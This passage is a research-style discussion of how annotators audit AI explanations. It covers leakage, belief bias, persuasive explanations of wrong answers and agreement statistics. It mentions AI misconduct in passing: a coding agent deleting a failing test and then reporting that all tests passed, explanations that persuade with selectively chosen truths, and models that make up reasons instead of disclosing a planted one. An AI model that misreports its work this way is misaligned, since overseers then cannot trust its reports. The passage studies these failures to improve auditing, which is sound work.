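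When a judge's verdict was wrong, the annotators recovered that verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human verdict from 2%. For the remaining 11%, they mostly couldn't tell. When the judge's verdict was right, they recovered it from 85%. Wrong verdicts were about as easy to recover as right ones, so how clearly an explanation points to a verdict doesn't indicate whether the verdict is right. The pattern was similar in six languages when a program that estimates which verdict follows from a text replaced the annotators. On wrong verdicts, the program arrived at the judge's verdict about 66% of the time and the human one about 18%.

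"Wrong" is a little strong here, because only one person labelled each comparison before a reviewer checked it, and people can reasonably disagree about writing. But the annotators who read only the explanations could not notice even a plain factual error. For example, if a judge prefers a response because it gives the correct title of an actor's first film, someone has to look up the film to check that the title is correct.

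### When the explanation gives the answer away

*PRIMEAPE* instructed annotators recovering verdicts from explanations to give a stated conclusion priority over the reasons. In one training example, the explanation reports several factual errors in response B and none in A, but ends with "Final verdict: B". The right answer was B, and annotators also had to tick a box for contradictory reasoning. They ticked it for only 1.8% of the judges' explanations, but the example shows that a reader can recover a decision from an explanation that gives no support for it.

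Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, use the term label leakage for cases where an explanation directly gives away the system's answer. A reader's success in predicting the answer then doesn't show that the reasons are good. To correct for this, they have an observer, either a person or another model, try to predict the answer three times: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together.

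1. Sort the explanations into two groups. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer predicted the answer from it alone.
2. In each group, take the observer's accuracy with both the question and the explanation, and subtract the accuracy with only the question. This shows how much the explanations helped.
3. Average the two differences, giving each group equal weight whatever its size.

Suppose a system writes 100 explanations, and 80 of them leak the answer. For those 80, the observer's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% when the explanation is added to the question. For the other 20, it falls from 70% to 60%. Overall accuracy rises from 86% to 88%, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is (5 − 10) / 2 = −2.5 points because the explanations that don't leak the answer are misleading.

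The correction made a large difference. On commonsense questions, one system's explanations let the observer predict 92.3% of its answers, compared with 90.1% for human explanations. After the correction, the system's explanations scored −1.3 and the human explanations scored 14.7.

An explanation that leaks the answer can still be a good one. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the human explanations for the commonsense questions leaked, and about 97% of those for the entailment task. For a question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, the explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" gives away the answer "exhaustion", but it also gives a reason. A complete argument usually lets a reader predict the answer, so the researchers compared explanations within the leaking and non-leaking groups instead of throwing out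 the ones that leaked. For the same reason, their test for leakage can't distinguish a bare restatement from a full argument.

For most of this work, the observer was the language model T5. The researchers checked it by playing the observer themselves on 600 items. Nobody could see the same item in two versions, since a person who has read the explanation can no longer guess from the question alone. They therefore needed 1,800 responses to cover less than 1% of the data. Their judgements correlated fairly well with T5's on which explanations leaked (0.53), but less well on how much individual explanations helped (0.29).

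Leakage can also affect ordinary ratings. Hase and colleagues had crowd workers rate explanations from 1 to 5. On commonsense questions, the average rating was 2.58 when T5 could guess the answer from the explanation alone and 2.44 when it couldn't. For entailment, the averages were 3.21 and 3.02. These differences are small, but leakage was more closely related to the ratings than anything else the researchers tested, and the ratings had no clear relation to how much an explanation helped. Workers may give an explanation some credit just because it mentions the answer.

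Another approach is to delete the sentences that state the verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues removed every sentence containing a word such as "better", "preferred" or "equally" and reran their automatic test. Among the explanations that still had some text left, recovery of wrong verdicts fell only from 64% to 59%, so the explanations usually pointed to the judge's verdict even without an explicit statement of preference. However, the deletion missed sentences like "Response B is more natural" and removed actual reasons that contained a listed word, such as "better sentence structure".

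Neither method checks whether the reasons are true. The explanation "There is a person riding a surfboard on a wave" would help an observer predict the answer "surfing" and might raise the adjusted score, even if the picture showed a dog instead. Only an annotator who can see the picture would mark the explanation down.

### How much context is practical?

An annotator can look at a picture in a moment, but a court file may run to thousands of pages, and an AI agent's log may contain several hundred steps. How much of this material an annotator needs depends on the kind of mistake they are looking for. An annotator looking for false claims has to check only what the explanation asserts, so the work grows with the length of the explanation. Finding omissions requires knowing what else is in the file or log, so the work grows with the length of that record instead.

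Suppose a coding agent reports that its change is safe because all the tests passed. An annotator can confirm within a minute that they passed by searching the log for the test run. But if the agent had deleted a failing test forty steps earlier, the annotator would have to read that part of the log too to find out. A chatbot might refuse a request because of something the user wrote earlier in a long conversation. An annotator can easily find the remark, but has to read on to see whether the user later took it back. In a legal case, an annotator can check a date against one document, but needs a wider search and some legal knowledge to notice that the explanation omits an earlier ruling.

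Clear rules make omissions easier to find. In the hotel bill example, the annotator knows to look for a manager's approval. An auditor can list the facts to check in advance for each type of decision. The list won't include exceptions nobody thought of, and it works less well in areas like law, where almost any fact might be relevant.

Summaries and excerpts give annotators less to read, but they can omit the same evidence as the explanation. In the wedding example, the caption summarized the photograph accurately but left out what mattered. The risk is greater if the system under audit chooses the excerpts, because a model that missed a document when making its decision may well miss it again. It would be safer for someone else to choose them, or to give annotators the whole file with a search function and links to the passages that the explanation relies on.

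Researchers often avoid the problem by choosing cases that are easy to check. Annotators for *PRIMEAPE* took 12 minutes per comparison, including checking facts and writing five explanations, even though each comparison had only a short instruction and two responses averaging a little over 200 words each. They were instructed to reject cases that were unclear or that needed specialist knowledge or more than 15 minutes of fact-checking, and they rejected 245 of 2,450 comparisons. This is sensible for a benchmark, but an auditor who did the same would learn nothing about the cases where a bad explanation is hardest to spot.

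To reduce costs, annotators could check the cited passages in every sampled case and read the whole file in only a random subset. Suppose they check 200 cases and read 40 of the files in full. If the full readings reveal serious omissions in 6 of the 40 that the quicker check missed, the quicker check probably misses serious omissions in about 15% of all cases. With only 40 files, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. The auditor could use this estimate to decide whether to read more files in full.

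## What happens when the decision itself is wrong?

Annotators who think a decision is wrong tend to mark down its explanation, even when asked only whether it supports the decision. A persuasive explanation can also convince annotators that a wrong decision is right. In both cases, the rating of the explanation gets mixed up with the annotator's opinion of the decision, which is a confounder.

In pilot studies, Wiegreffe and colleagues found it hard not to be biased against an explanation when they disagreed with the answer it explained. They also struggled when they thought more than one answer was correct. They had designed the rating task themselves, so crowd workers probably have at least as much difficulty.

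Judging an explanation by whether its conclusion seems right is reasonable in everyday life. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, describes the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory that people more readily accept explanations that fit what they already believe. Someone who has just been to the shops and found them open is right to distrust a friend's explanation of why they are shut. But an auditor wants to know both whether the decision was right and whether the explanation supports it, and this habit confuses the two questions.

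Belief bias can also change which explanation method looks best. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, studied methods that measure how much each part of an input affected a model's prediction. The best-performing methods changed when they controlled for participants' prior beliefs by using models of varying quality and deliberately misleading examples.

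### Arguments that change people's minds

The best evidence that explanations change opinions of answers comes from Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 50 questions from each of two commonsense datasets, CommonsenseQA and Social IQA, which is about social situations. They paired each question with its reference answer and with one randomly chosen wrong answer, making 200 question-answer pairs. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote two short arguments, one that the answer was plausible and one that it was implausible. They told it to argue the assigned side "no matter what" and to be as creative as necessary.

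Annotators rated how plausible each answer was on a five-point scale: impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely and very likely. They saw the answer with the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each pair in each condition, producing 3,000 new ratings. The researchers compared these with 1,000 ratings from an earlier study in which annotators had seen the same pairs without any argument.

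| Average plausibility (1 to 5) | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA, right answers | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social IQA, wrong answers | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CommonsenseQA, right answers | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong answers | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments in favour of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points on Social IQA and 0.45 on CommonsenseQA, and lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Annotators who read an argument for each answer still rated right answers higher on average, but by a smaller margin than people who read no arguments. The margin was 1.03 points instead of 1.76 on Social IQA, and 1.05 instead of 1.94 on CommonsenseQA.

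An argument for a wrong answer might raise the answer's rating by bringing up a possibility that the reader may not have considered. One question asks what a police officer will want to do after pulling over a speeding driver, and the wrong answer is "run away from the driver". GPT-4o argued that the officer might do so if the driver became dangerous. This adds no evidence, but when annotators saw it together with an argument against the answer, the average rating still went up by 0.8.

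The drop for right answers is more surprising. Palta and colleagues suggest that it relates to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle of conversation that speakers should give as much information as necessary and no more. If someone bothers to argue that an obvious answer is "plausible", a listener may infer that it is only plausible and not very likely. For example, "music room" is the right answer to a question about where a teacher was playing the piano and explaining a song to students. Annotators rated it a full point lower after reading that it was plausible because schools usually keep pianos there.

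The researchers call this "one possible explanation", and they didn't test it. They could do so by having the arguments say "very likely" instead of "plausible". There are other candidates:

- The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. If its annotators used the top of the scale more freely, right answers would seem to drop even if the arguments had no effect.
- Right answers started above 4 on a scale that ends at 5, so they had more room to fall than to rise.
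- A poor argument can create doubt. For the wrong answer that a man who has just moved house will want to "reload his things", GPT-4o argued that reloading could mean rearranging the furniture, and the rating fell by 1.2. Some arguments for right answers may have backfired in the same way.

The evidence that favourable arguments affected ratings overall is also weaker on Social IQA than on CommonsenseQA. A test for a change in the distribution of ratings gave *p* = 0.069 on Social IQA, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05, and *p* = 0.001 on CommonsenseQA. However, the test combined right and wrong answers, whose average ratings moved in opposite directions.

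The new ratings alone show that arguments influence people. Wrong answers scored 0.96 points higher on Social IQA with an argument for them than with one against them, and 0.90 points higher on CommonsenseQA. The size of the effect may not carry over to other kinds of decision, because the study covered only English-language commonsense questions, annotators in the United States and arguments by a single model. Commonsense answers are also a matter of degree. A dropped glass will probably break, but it might bounce if it lands on a trampoline. In a legal case or an expense claim, documents may settle the point regardless of the argument.

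### Making a wrong answer look right

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, call an explanation "adversarially helpful" if it makes a wrong answer look right. For each of 500 commonsense questions, they picked a "second-best" answer, only slightly worse than the reference answer. Three language models then explained why the second-best answer was correct. Crowd workers rated how convincing the answer was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation.

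Workers' average rating of the wrong answers rose from 2.96 to 3.53 after they read GPT-4's explanations, but only from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. All three increases were statistically significant. But the average ratings before workers read any explanation differed by up to 0.78, even though the answers were the same. That gap is larger than any of the increases, so differences between the groups of workers probably account for much of the variation between models. The workers also agreed poorly with one another. And since the study included no explanations of right answers, it can't show whether explanations raise ratings of wrong answers more than ratings of right ones.

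The explanations were also atypical, because the prompt told the models to "convince the audience" that the answer was definitely correct and not to acknowledge that other options were possible. A system that explains its own decisions may have no such instruction, but if it is confidently wrong, it may well produce similar explanations.

The workers also rated the explanations for factual correctness, and GPT-4's averaged 4.68 out of 5. Such explanations can score this well because, as Ajwani and colleagues point out, they usually present truths selectively instead of saying anything false. Using another model to identify persuasion techniques, they found selective evidence in 79% of GPT-4's explanations of commonsense answers. In textual entailment, more than 90% of the explanations reframed the question. One sentence pair describes two boys throwing pebbles into a body of water, and the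 second sentence follows from the first. GPT-4 had to argue for the label "neutral", which means that the first sentence doesn't settle whether the second is true. It argued that the second sentence left out details such as the boys' clothes.

In that argument, "neutral" has a different meaning from the one in the task. An annotator with the definition at hand can spot the switch, but one who relies on memory might miss it. The same could happen with the hotel bill if the model rejects the claim because "the manager's approval is dated after the stay". The date is right, and the objection sounds like a rule a company would have. Only an annotator who checks the policy will find that it doesn't specify when a manager has to approve a bill.

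Showing readers arguments for and against an answer may make them less gullible. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had people judge answers to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them to check. Half of the answers were correct. Participants accepted 57.3% of answers when they saw only the answer, 66.0% when they also saw an explanation in its favour, and 57.3% when they saw arguments for and against it. An auditor could also show annotators a counterargument, but only after they have rated the original explanation. Otherwise, they may credit or blame the explanation for points it doesn't contain.

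### Rating only the correct decisions

The simplest way to avoid the confounder is not to rate explanations of wrong decisions. *e-ViL* does this and scores them as zero. The researchers call the rule behind these scores a "simplified scenario" that they assumed "for now", in line with earlier work.

Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that rating explanations only for correct answers may overestimate the quality of a model's explanations, because the questions it gets right are probably easier than average and may also be easier to explain. The problem is worse for weak models. On the film-scene dataset VCR, Park and colleagues' model answered only 39.0% of the questions correctly, so nobody rated its explanations for the other 61%. The best model, e-UG, answered 69.8% correctly, so its sample probably included harder questions.

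The researchers decided against comparing the models on questions that all of them had answered correctly, because this would have favoured the questions that the weakest model could answer, and because future models might get some of those questions wrong.

Automatically scoring every explanation of a wrong answer as zero doesn't distinguish nonsense from explanations that could mislead a customer or a judge. The method also requires knowing which decisions are correct. Benchmarks come with reference answers, but an organisation that audits its own system usually has to pay someone to work them out.

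### Explaining the reference answer instead

Wiegreffe and colleagues instead gave GPT-3 the reference answer to explain, whether or not it would have chosen it. They told annotators to pretend the answer was correct even if they disagreed, and hid the other options for the commonsense questions to make this easier. They could then use a random sample of questions, including ones GPT-3 would have got wrong.

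Annotators need the instruction to pretend because some reference answers are odd. In CommonsenseQA, for example, the reference answer for what people sometimes do when they find a good deal is "fight each other". The researchers' example explanation is that shops sometimes have only a few of the items on sale, which can lead to fights between customers. An annotator who thinks the answer is silly can still see that this is a reason for it.

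It is unclear how well people can pretend that a wrong answer is right. Someone who finds an answer absurd may unintentionally give its explanation a lower rating. Hiding the other options also puts some good explanations at a disadvantage. ECQA, one of the human-written datasets in the study, explains both why the right option is right and why the others are wrong. Much of such an explanation is irrelevant to an annotator who can't see the other options.

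The researchers also checked whether GPT-3 explained an answer better if it would have chosen that answer. They had it answer the same 250 questions per task separately, without explanations. It got 50.8% of the commonsense questions and 46% of the entailment questions right, compared with 20% and 33% for random guessing. They then split the ratings of its explanations by whether its own answer had been right. The paper reports average ratings from −1 (all no) to 1 (all yes), and the table shows them as approximate percentages of positive ratings.

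| Positive ratings | Commonsense: GPT-3 right | Commonsense: GPT-3 wrong | Entailment: GPT-3 right | Entailment: GPT-3 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable overall | 75% | 75% | 45% | 55% |
| Supports the answer | 85% | 65% | 40% | 55% |
| Adds new information | 50% | 65% | 45% | 60% |

Annotators rated the explanations similarly overall, whether or not GPT-3 had predicted the answer correctly. For commonsense questions, the original average acceptability ratings were the same to the nearest decimal place. The main exception was support for the answer, which was about 20 points higher when GPT-3 had answered commonsense questions correctly, but about 15 points lower when it had answered entailment questions correctly. Because these differences go in opposite directions, it's hard to say that being right made GPT-3's explanations more supportive in general.

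This comparison shows that GPT-3 could explain an answer it would not have given about as acceptably as one it would. It doesn't show that annotators accept explanations of wrong answers, because every explanation was for the reference answer. The researchers concluded that GPT-3's explanations were not faithful enough for real-world use, since a model that can explain answers it would not give equally well may not be explaining why it chose the answers it did.

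For the same reason, this method doesn't suit an audit of a live system. Suppose a system wrongly rejects an employee's hotel claim, and the auditor has it explain why the claim should be approved. The explanation may be excellent, but the employee never received it, and the auditor still has to find out whether the reason given for the rejection was any good. The method is more useful for comparing how well different models explain the same answers.

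### Asking about support and agreement separately

An auditor can show annotators the system's decision and explanation, then ask separately whether the explanation supports the decision and whether the decision is correct. People can judge these separately to some extent. Readers in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues could usually tell which verdict an explanation supported, even when the verdict was wrong.

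Asking about the decision and the explanation separately doesn't remove the confounder, because annotators who think the decision is wrong may still rate its explanation harshly. The order also matters. Annotators who first say that a decision is wrong may feel they should reject its explanation to be consistent. If they read the explanation first, it may persuade them that the decision is right.

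One solution is for annotators to work through each case in steps:

1. They read the file and record what they would have decided, before seeing the system's decision.
2. They see the decision and the explanation and rate whether the explanation supports the decision, noting anything false or missing.
3. They say whether they now think the decision is correct, and give a reason if they have changed their minds.

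The first step resembles the one in *e-ViL*, except that the auditor keeps the ratings of people who disagree. If annotators change their minds between the first and third steps, the explanation may have persuaded them, or it may have pointed them to a document they had overlooked, so the reason matters. For a judgement of the decision that the explanation can't have influenced, the auditor can use the answer from the first step or ask people who never see the explanation.

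The auditor can also estimate how much disagreement with the decisions affects the ratings. Suppose several annotators rate the same contested cases, and 80% of those who agree with the decisions say the explanations support them, compared with 50% of those who disagree. The 30-point gap can't come from differences in the explanations, because both groups read the same ones. But bias may not account for all of it. Some of the people who disagree may have noticed a manager's approval that the others missed, in which case they are right to reject the decision and mark down the explanation. Their notes from the second step should show whether they noticed it.

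This method suits a live system best of the three. It covers the decisions the system made, including the wrong ones, and can begin before anyone knows which are wrong. Its main drawback is the extra work, since annotators have to decide every case themselves before rating an explanation.

### Can an explanation justify a wrong decision?

The rule that explanations of wrong decisions always score zero has some logic behind it. If the reasons are true and the decision follows from them, the decision has to be right. So when a decision is wrong, the argument for it must contain a false statement, an omission or a faulty step. This is hard to dispute for decisions that follow strictly from rules and a complete file. For example, if the manager's approval is in the file, no honest explanation can adequately support rejecting the hotel bill.

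Many decisions rest on evidence that makes them likely to be right but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a manager approved the hotel bill over the phone and nobody recorded it. The system rejects the claim and explains that "the bill of $260 exceeds the $200 limit and the file contains no manager's approval". The employee was entitled to the money, so in that sense the decision was wrong. Yet the explanation fully supports the decision given the evidence available to the system, and an annotator should pass it. If the annotator gave it a score of zero, the developers would look for a mistake in the model's reasoning, when the fault lies in the company's record-keeping.

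Reference answers can also be wrong or debatable. When that happens, the zero rule punishes a good explanation for somebody else's labelling error.

Giving every explanation of a wrong decision a score of zero also hides differences between those explanations. If a system rejects a claim because it misread $160 as $260, an explanation that mentions $260 lets the employee spot the mistake immediately, but it gets the same score as "This claim breaches company policy".

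The danger of scoring support separately is that it can reward a system for defending its mistakes. Suppose an auditor checks 200 decisions, of which 170 are right and 30 are wrong:

| | Explanation supports decision | Explanation doesn't support decision |
|---|---|---|
| Decision right | 136 | 34 |
| Decision wrong | 12 | 18 |

Annotators find that 148 of the 200 explanations, or 74%, support their decisions, but 12 of those 148 decisions are wrong. The next year, the system makes as many mistakes but explains them more persuasively, and that number grows from 12 to 24. The share of supported decisions rises to 80%, which looks like progress. Under the zero rule, which gives no credit for explaining a wrong decision, the score would be 136 out of 200, or 68%, in both years. The zero rule therefore protects better against a misleading headline figure, but it would also hide the doubling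 of persuasive explanations for wrong decisions.

It makes sense to record support and correctness separately and to publish figures for all four combinations instead of a single score. The auditor should then review the cases where the decision was wrong but the explanation seemed to support it. In some, evidence will have been missing from the file, and in others the reference answer will have been wrong. In the rest, the annotators probably missed something that should be added to the list of facts to check next time.

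## How far do annotators agree, and what do the figures mean?

When two annotators disagree about whether an explanation supports a decision, its rating depends on who read it. If annotators rarely agree, another group could give the same system quite a different score. Researchers therefore usually have several people rate the same explanations and report how often they agree. Agreement doesn't make a rating correct, however. Two annotators who both skip the file may agree that "The hotel bill of $260 exceeds the $200 limit" justifies rejecting the claim, and miss the manager's approval in the file.

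### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of explanations that two annotators rate the same way. It is easy to understand, but some of it is due to chance. Two annotators who each pass 94% of explanations at random will give the same rating about 89% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the raw agreement, and *C* is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random. The top of the fraction is how much the annotators' agreement exceeds chance, and the bottom is the most it could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

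Suppose that in each of two audits, two annotators rate 100 explanations as pass or fail and agree on 92 of them. Nearly all the explanations pass in the first audit, and about half pass in the second. In both audits, each annotator is the stricter one in four of the eight disagreements.

| | Nearly everything passes | About half passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90 | 46 |
| Both fail | 2 | 46 |
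| One passes, one fails | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance (kappa) | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

In the first audit, each annotator passes 94 explanations and fails 6. By chance, both would pass 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of the explanations and both would fail 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4%, so *C* is 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. In the second audit, each annotator passes 50, *C* is 0.5, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

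When nearly every explanation passes, chance accounts for most of the agreement, and kappa depends on the few failures. In the first audit, ten explanations failed with at least one annotator, but only two failed with both. In the second, 54 failed with at least one and 46 with both. The purpose of an audit is to find failures, and the first audit's annotators mostly found different ones, so its low kappa reflects a real problem. That kappa is also sensitive to single judgments. If both annotators had failed one of the eight disputed explanations, it would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42.

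### What Gwet's AC1 does about it

Some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two options, *C* is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the average pass rate. In the first audit that is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. In the second, *C* is again 0.5, so AC1 equals kappa. AC1's estimate of chance agreement shrinks as one rating becomes more common, while kappa's grows, so AC1 stays close to the raw agreement when nearly everything passes.

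That makes AC1 steadier, but AC1 can also be high when raters don't find the same problems. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that uses a language model to check answers to questions about documents. For one document, the tool and two annotators judged whether the passages a system had retrieved supported each of 175 statements in its answers. On average, the tool agreed with the annotators on 93.1% of the statements. AC1 was 0.926, but kappa was −0.010.

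Only one set of counts fits the published figures. One annotator marked 15 statements as unsupported, and the other marked 7 of the same 15. The tool marked only one, which neither annotator had marked. So the tool agreed with the annotators on 93% of the statements but found none of the problems they found. The annotators agreed with each other on 95.4%, only about two points more, but their kappa was 0.615 because they both marked the same seven statements. Rehman and colleagues describe the tool's raw agreement and AC1 as very strong and attribute its low kappa to the shortage of unsupported statements. The shortage does lower kappa, but kappa is still the most informative of the three figures here.

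Kappa is undefined when annotators pass every item. In *AVCORP* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pieces of reasoning written by models and passed them all. Chance agreement is then 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero. The paper also reports PABAK, a version of kappa that ignores how common each rating is. With two options, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so here it is 1, the maximum. But because every item passed, this score can't show whether the annotators would have noticed a failure or agreed about one.

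Auditors can avoid much of this trouble by publishing the counts in the first three rows of the table and how the disagreements divide between the annotators. Readers can then calculate any of these measures and see how many failures the annotators agreed on.

### Measures for more than two annotators

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. With three or more, researchers can average it over all the pairs or use Fleiss' kappa. For Fleiss' kappa, *A* is the share of rating pairs that match on each explanation, averaged over the explanations, and *C* is calculated from all the annotators' ratings pooled. Every explanation needs the same number of ratings, but different people can rate different explanations.

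Wiegreffe and colleagues had three crowd workers judge whether each of 1,250 explanations that GPT-3 had written for commonsense answers was acceptable. The workers were unanimous on 695, accepting 397 and rejecting 298, and split two to one on the other 555.

1. In a unanimous judgement, all three pairs of workers agree. In a two-to-one split, one pair in three does. So *A* is (695 + 555/3) / 1,250 = 0.704.
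2. Workers accepted the explanation in 55.3% of all ratings. Two ratings picked at random would match with a probability of 0.553² + 0.447² = 0.506, which is *C*.
3. Fleiss' kappa is (0.704 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.40.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing ratings, such as those that *e-ViL* dropped because a worker had chosen a wrong answer. Researchers can also count some disagreements as worse than others. For numerical scales, they usually measure disagreement as the squared difference between scores. With that measure, a yes and a no on *e-ViL*'s scale count nine times as much as a yes and a weak yes, because they are three times as far apart. The same ratings can therefore give different alphas, depending on how researchers measure disagreement.

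With two options, there is only one kind of disagreement. Alpha for the 1,250 explanations is 0.40, the same as Fleiss' kappa. Like Cohen's kappa, both measures are sensitive to how common each rating is, and in the audit where nearly everything passes, both are 0.29 as well.

Papers often describe values from about 0.2 to 0.4 as "fair" and from 0.4 to 0.6 as "moderate". These labels are conventions and do not depend on how many explanations passed.

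### What studies have reported

The table below includes several kinds of judgement, not all of them justification ratings. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025), models explained why a law did or didn't apply to a case. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers judged whether answers to questions about news articles left anything out. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the researchers inserted into a model's reasoning a reason to leave an obvious name off a list, such as Einstein's off a list of great scientists. They then asked the model why the name was missing, and annotators labelled its reply.

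| Study | What annotators judged | Annotators per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | Explanations of commonsense answers, on seven ratings | 3 crowd workers who had passed an exam | alpha 0.48 |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | Explanations of entailment labels, on the same seven ratings | 3 crowd workers who had passed two exams | alpha 0.31 |
| Saha and colleagues | Grammar, support and generality of if-then rules | 3 trained crowd workers | alpha 0.4 to 0.6 |
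| Pawar and colleagues | Legal explanations, scored 0, 1 or 2 | At least 2 of the researchers | kappa 0.31 (83.7% raw) |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Whether an answer is complete | 5 crowd workers | Fleiss' kappa 0.33 |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 4 annotators | kappa 0.31 to 0.41, depending on the pair |
| Rehman and colleagues | Whether retrieved passages support a statement | 2 annotators with written instructions | kappa 0.60 to 0.75 (95% to 96% raw) |
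| Hao and colleagues | Whether a reply admits the planted reason, invents another or avoids the question | 3 annotators with written rules | kappa 0.87 |

The figures can't be ranked against each other, because the studies used different measures and different shares of items passed. Pawar and colleagues' annotators gave the same score to 83.7% of explanations. The kappa of 0.31 implies that chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement, because most explanations got the top score. The researchers note this and argue that kappa understates the agreement. However, high raw agreement doesn't show whether the annotators gave low scores to the same explanations.

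The figures for Wiegreffe and colleagues also need unpacking, because they pool all seven ratings. Alphas for the separate ratings vary much more:

| Explanations | Supports the answer | Acceptable overall | Grammar | All seven pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, commonsense | 0.45 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3, entailment | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| CoS-E (human, commonsense) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
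| ECQA (human, commonsense) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| e-SNLI (human, entailment) | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Pooling ratings across questions can make agreement look better than it is on most of the individual questions. Suppose annotators call nearly every explanation grammatical but say that most add nothing new. Their pooled ratings will match far more often than chance predicts, even if they never agree on which explanations are the exceptions.

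Nearly all of GPT-3's commonsense explanations were grammatical, so annotators had hardly any failures to agree on. The alpha of −0.01 for grammar is therefore not evidence that people can't recognise a grammatical sentence. The low alpha for support in ECQA may have partly the same cause, since workers mostly thought that the explanations did support the answer. In CoS-E, which mixes usable explanations with fragments unrelated to the question, alpha for support reaches 0.68, although the platform, qualifying exam and question wording were the same as for ECQA. An alpha describes one group's ratings of one set of explanations, and an auditor can't assume that it will carry over to another system.

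For support in GPT-3's entailment explanations, alpha was only 0.04. A shortage of negative ratings can't explain this, because only about 45% of the ratings were positive. With ratings so evenly divided, an alpha of 0.04 means that two workers gave the same answer about 52% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Support is the rating closest to a justification rating, and for these explanations one worker's answer was almost no help in predicting another's.

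### Why agreement varies so much

The wording of the question probably matters most. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked whether the new information in an explanation was relevant to justifying the answer, and deliberately let each worker decide what "relevant" meant. Hao and colleagues gave their annotators rules to apply in order. A reply that gave the planted reason as a reason for the omission was a disclosure. Any other reply that gave a specific reason was a fabrication, and the rest were evasive. The remaining disagreements were mostly about vague hints, such as a model's remark that it had "some concerns" about including the name.

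These annotators could also see the planted reason, so they mainly had to compare two texts. People who rate justifications rarely have anything so definite to compare them with. An auditor could make the task more definite by asking narrower questions, such as "Does the explanation say whether a manager approved the bill?" Annotators would probably agree more, but they would no longer be judging whether the explanation as a whole is adequate.

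Saha and colleagues instead restricted explanations to if-then rules, partly to make the ratings less subjective. This suits a study in which the researchers can set the format, but an auditor has to rate whatever the system wrote.

Annotators have more ways to disagree when a scale has more points. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of annotators scored model responses from 1 to 5. Despite having a scoring guide, an example of a response worth 5 and half an hour of training, they gave identical scores only 52.2% of the time. In 17.1% of cases, their scores were more than two points apart. They agreed most often on the lowest score and less often as scores rose.

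Reducing the number of options doesn't guarantee high agreement. Wadhwa and colleagues' workers had four options: complete, missing minor information, missing major information and missing everything. When the researchers merged the last three into one, Fleiss' kappa was still only 0.33. Hao and colleagues used three options and got a kappa of 0.87. Defining the options well seems to help more than reducing their number.

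The effects of training and expertise are harder to judge, because no two of these studies gave the same material to trained and untrained people. The annotators who scored responses from 1 to 5 often disagreed despite their training. Pawar and colleagues' annotators, who were co-authors of the paper, gave different scores to about one explanation in six. In *Play Favorites* (2025), in-house annotators trained on the study's guidelines rated model responses on several qualities, and all three agreed in 81% of cases. Expertise could lower agreement. If only one of two lawyers knows of an earlier ruling that an explanation should have mentioned, they will disagree about the explanation, whereas two laypeople would both have passed it.

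Annotators sometimes disagree about the decision itself. Chen and colleagues' four annotators often chose different labels for the same pair of sentences. One used "neutral" most often, and another was the most likely to see a contradiction. As the previous section described, people who reject a decision tend to mark down its explanation, so disagreement about labels probably carries over to ratings of explanations.

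Agreement can also be low when annotators choose between two explanations. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' head-to-head comparisons, alpha ranged from 0.5 down to 0.05. One of the lowest figures, 0.14, came from a nearly even comparison, in which workers chose the human explanation 49.9% of the time and GPT-3's 43.2%. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) also reports low alpha when annotators ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts. It suggests that one-place differences in rank and a tendency to rank explanations as ties lowered the figure.

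### Choosing annotators who agree

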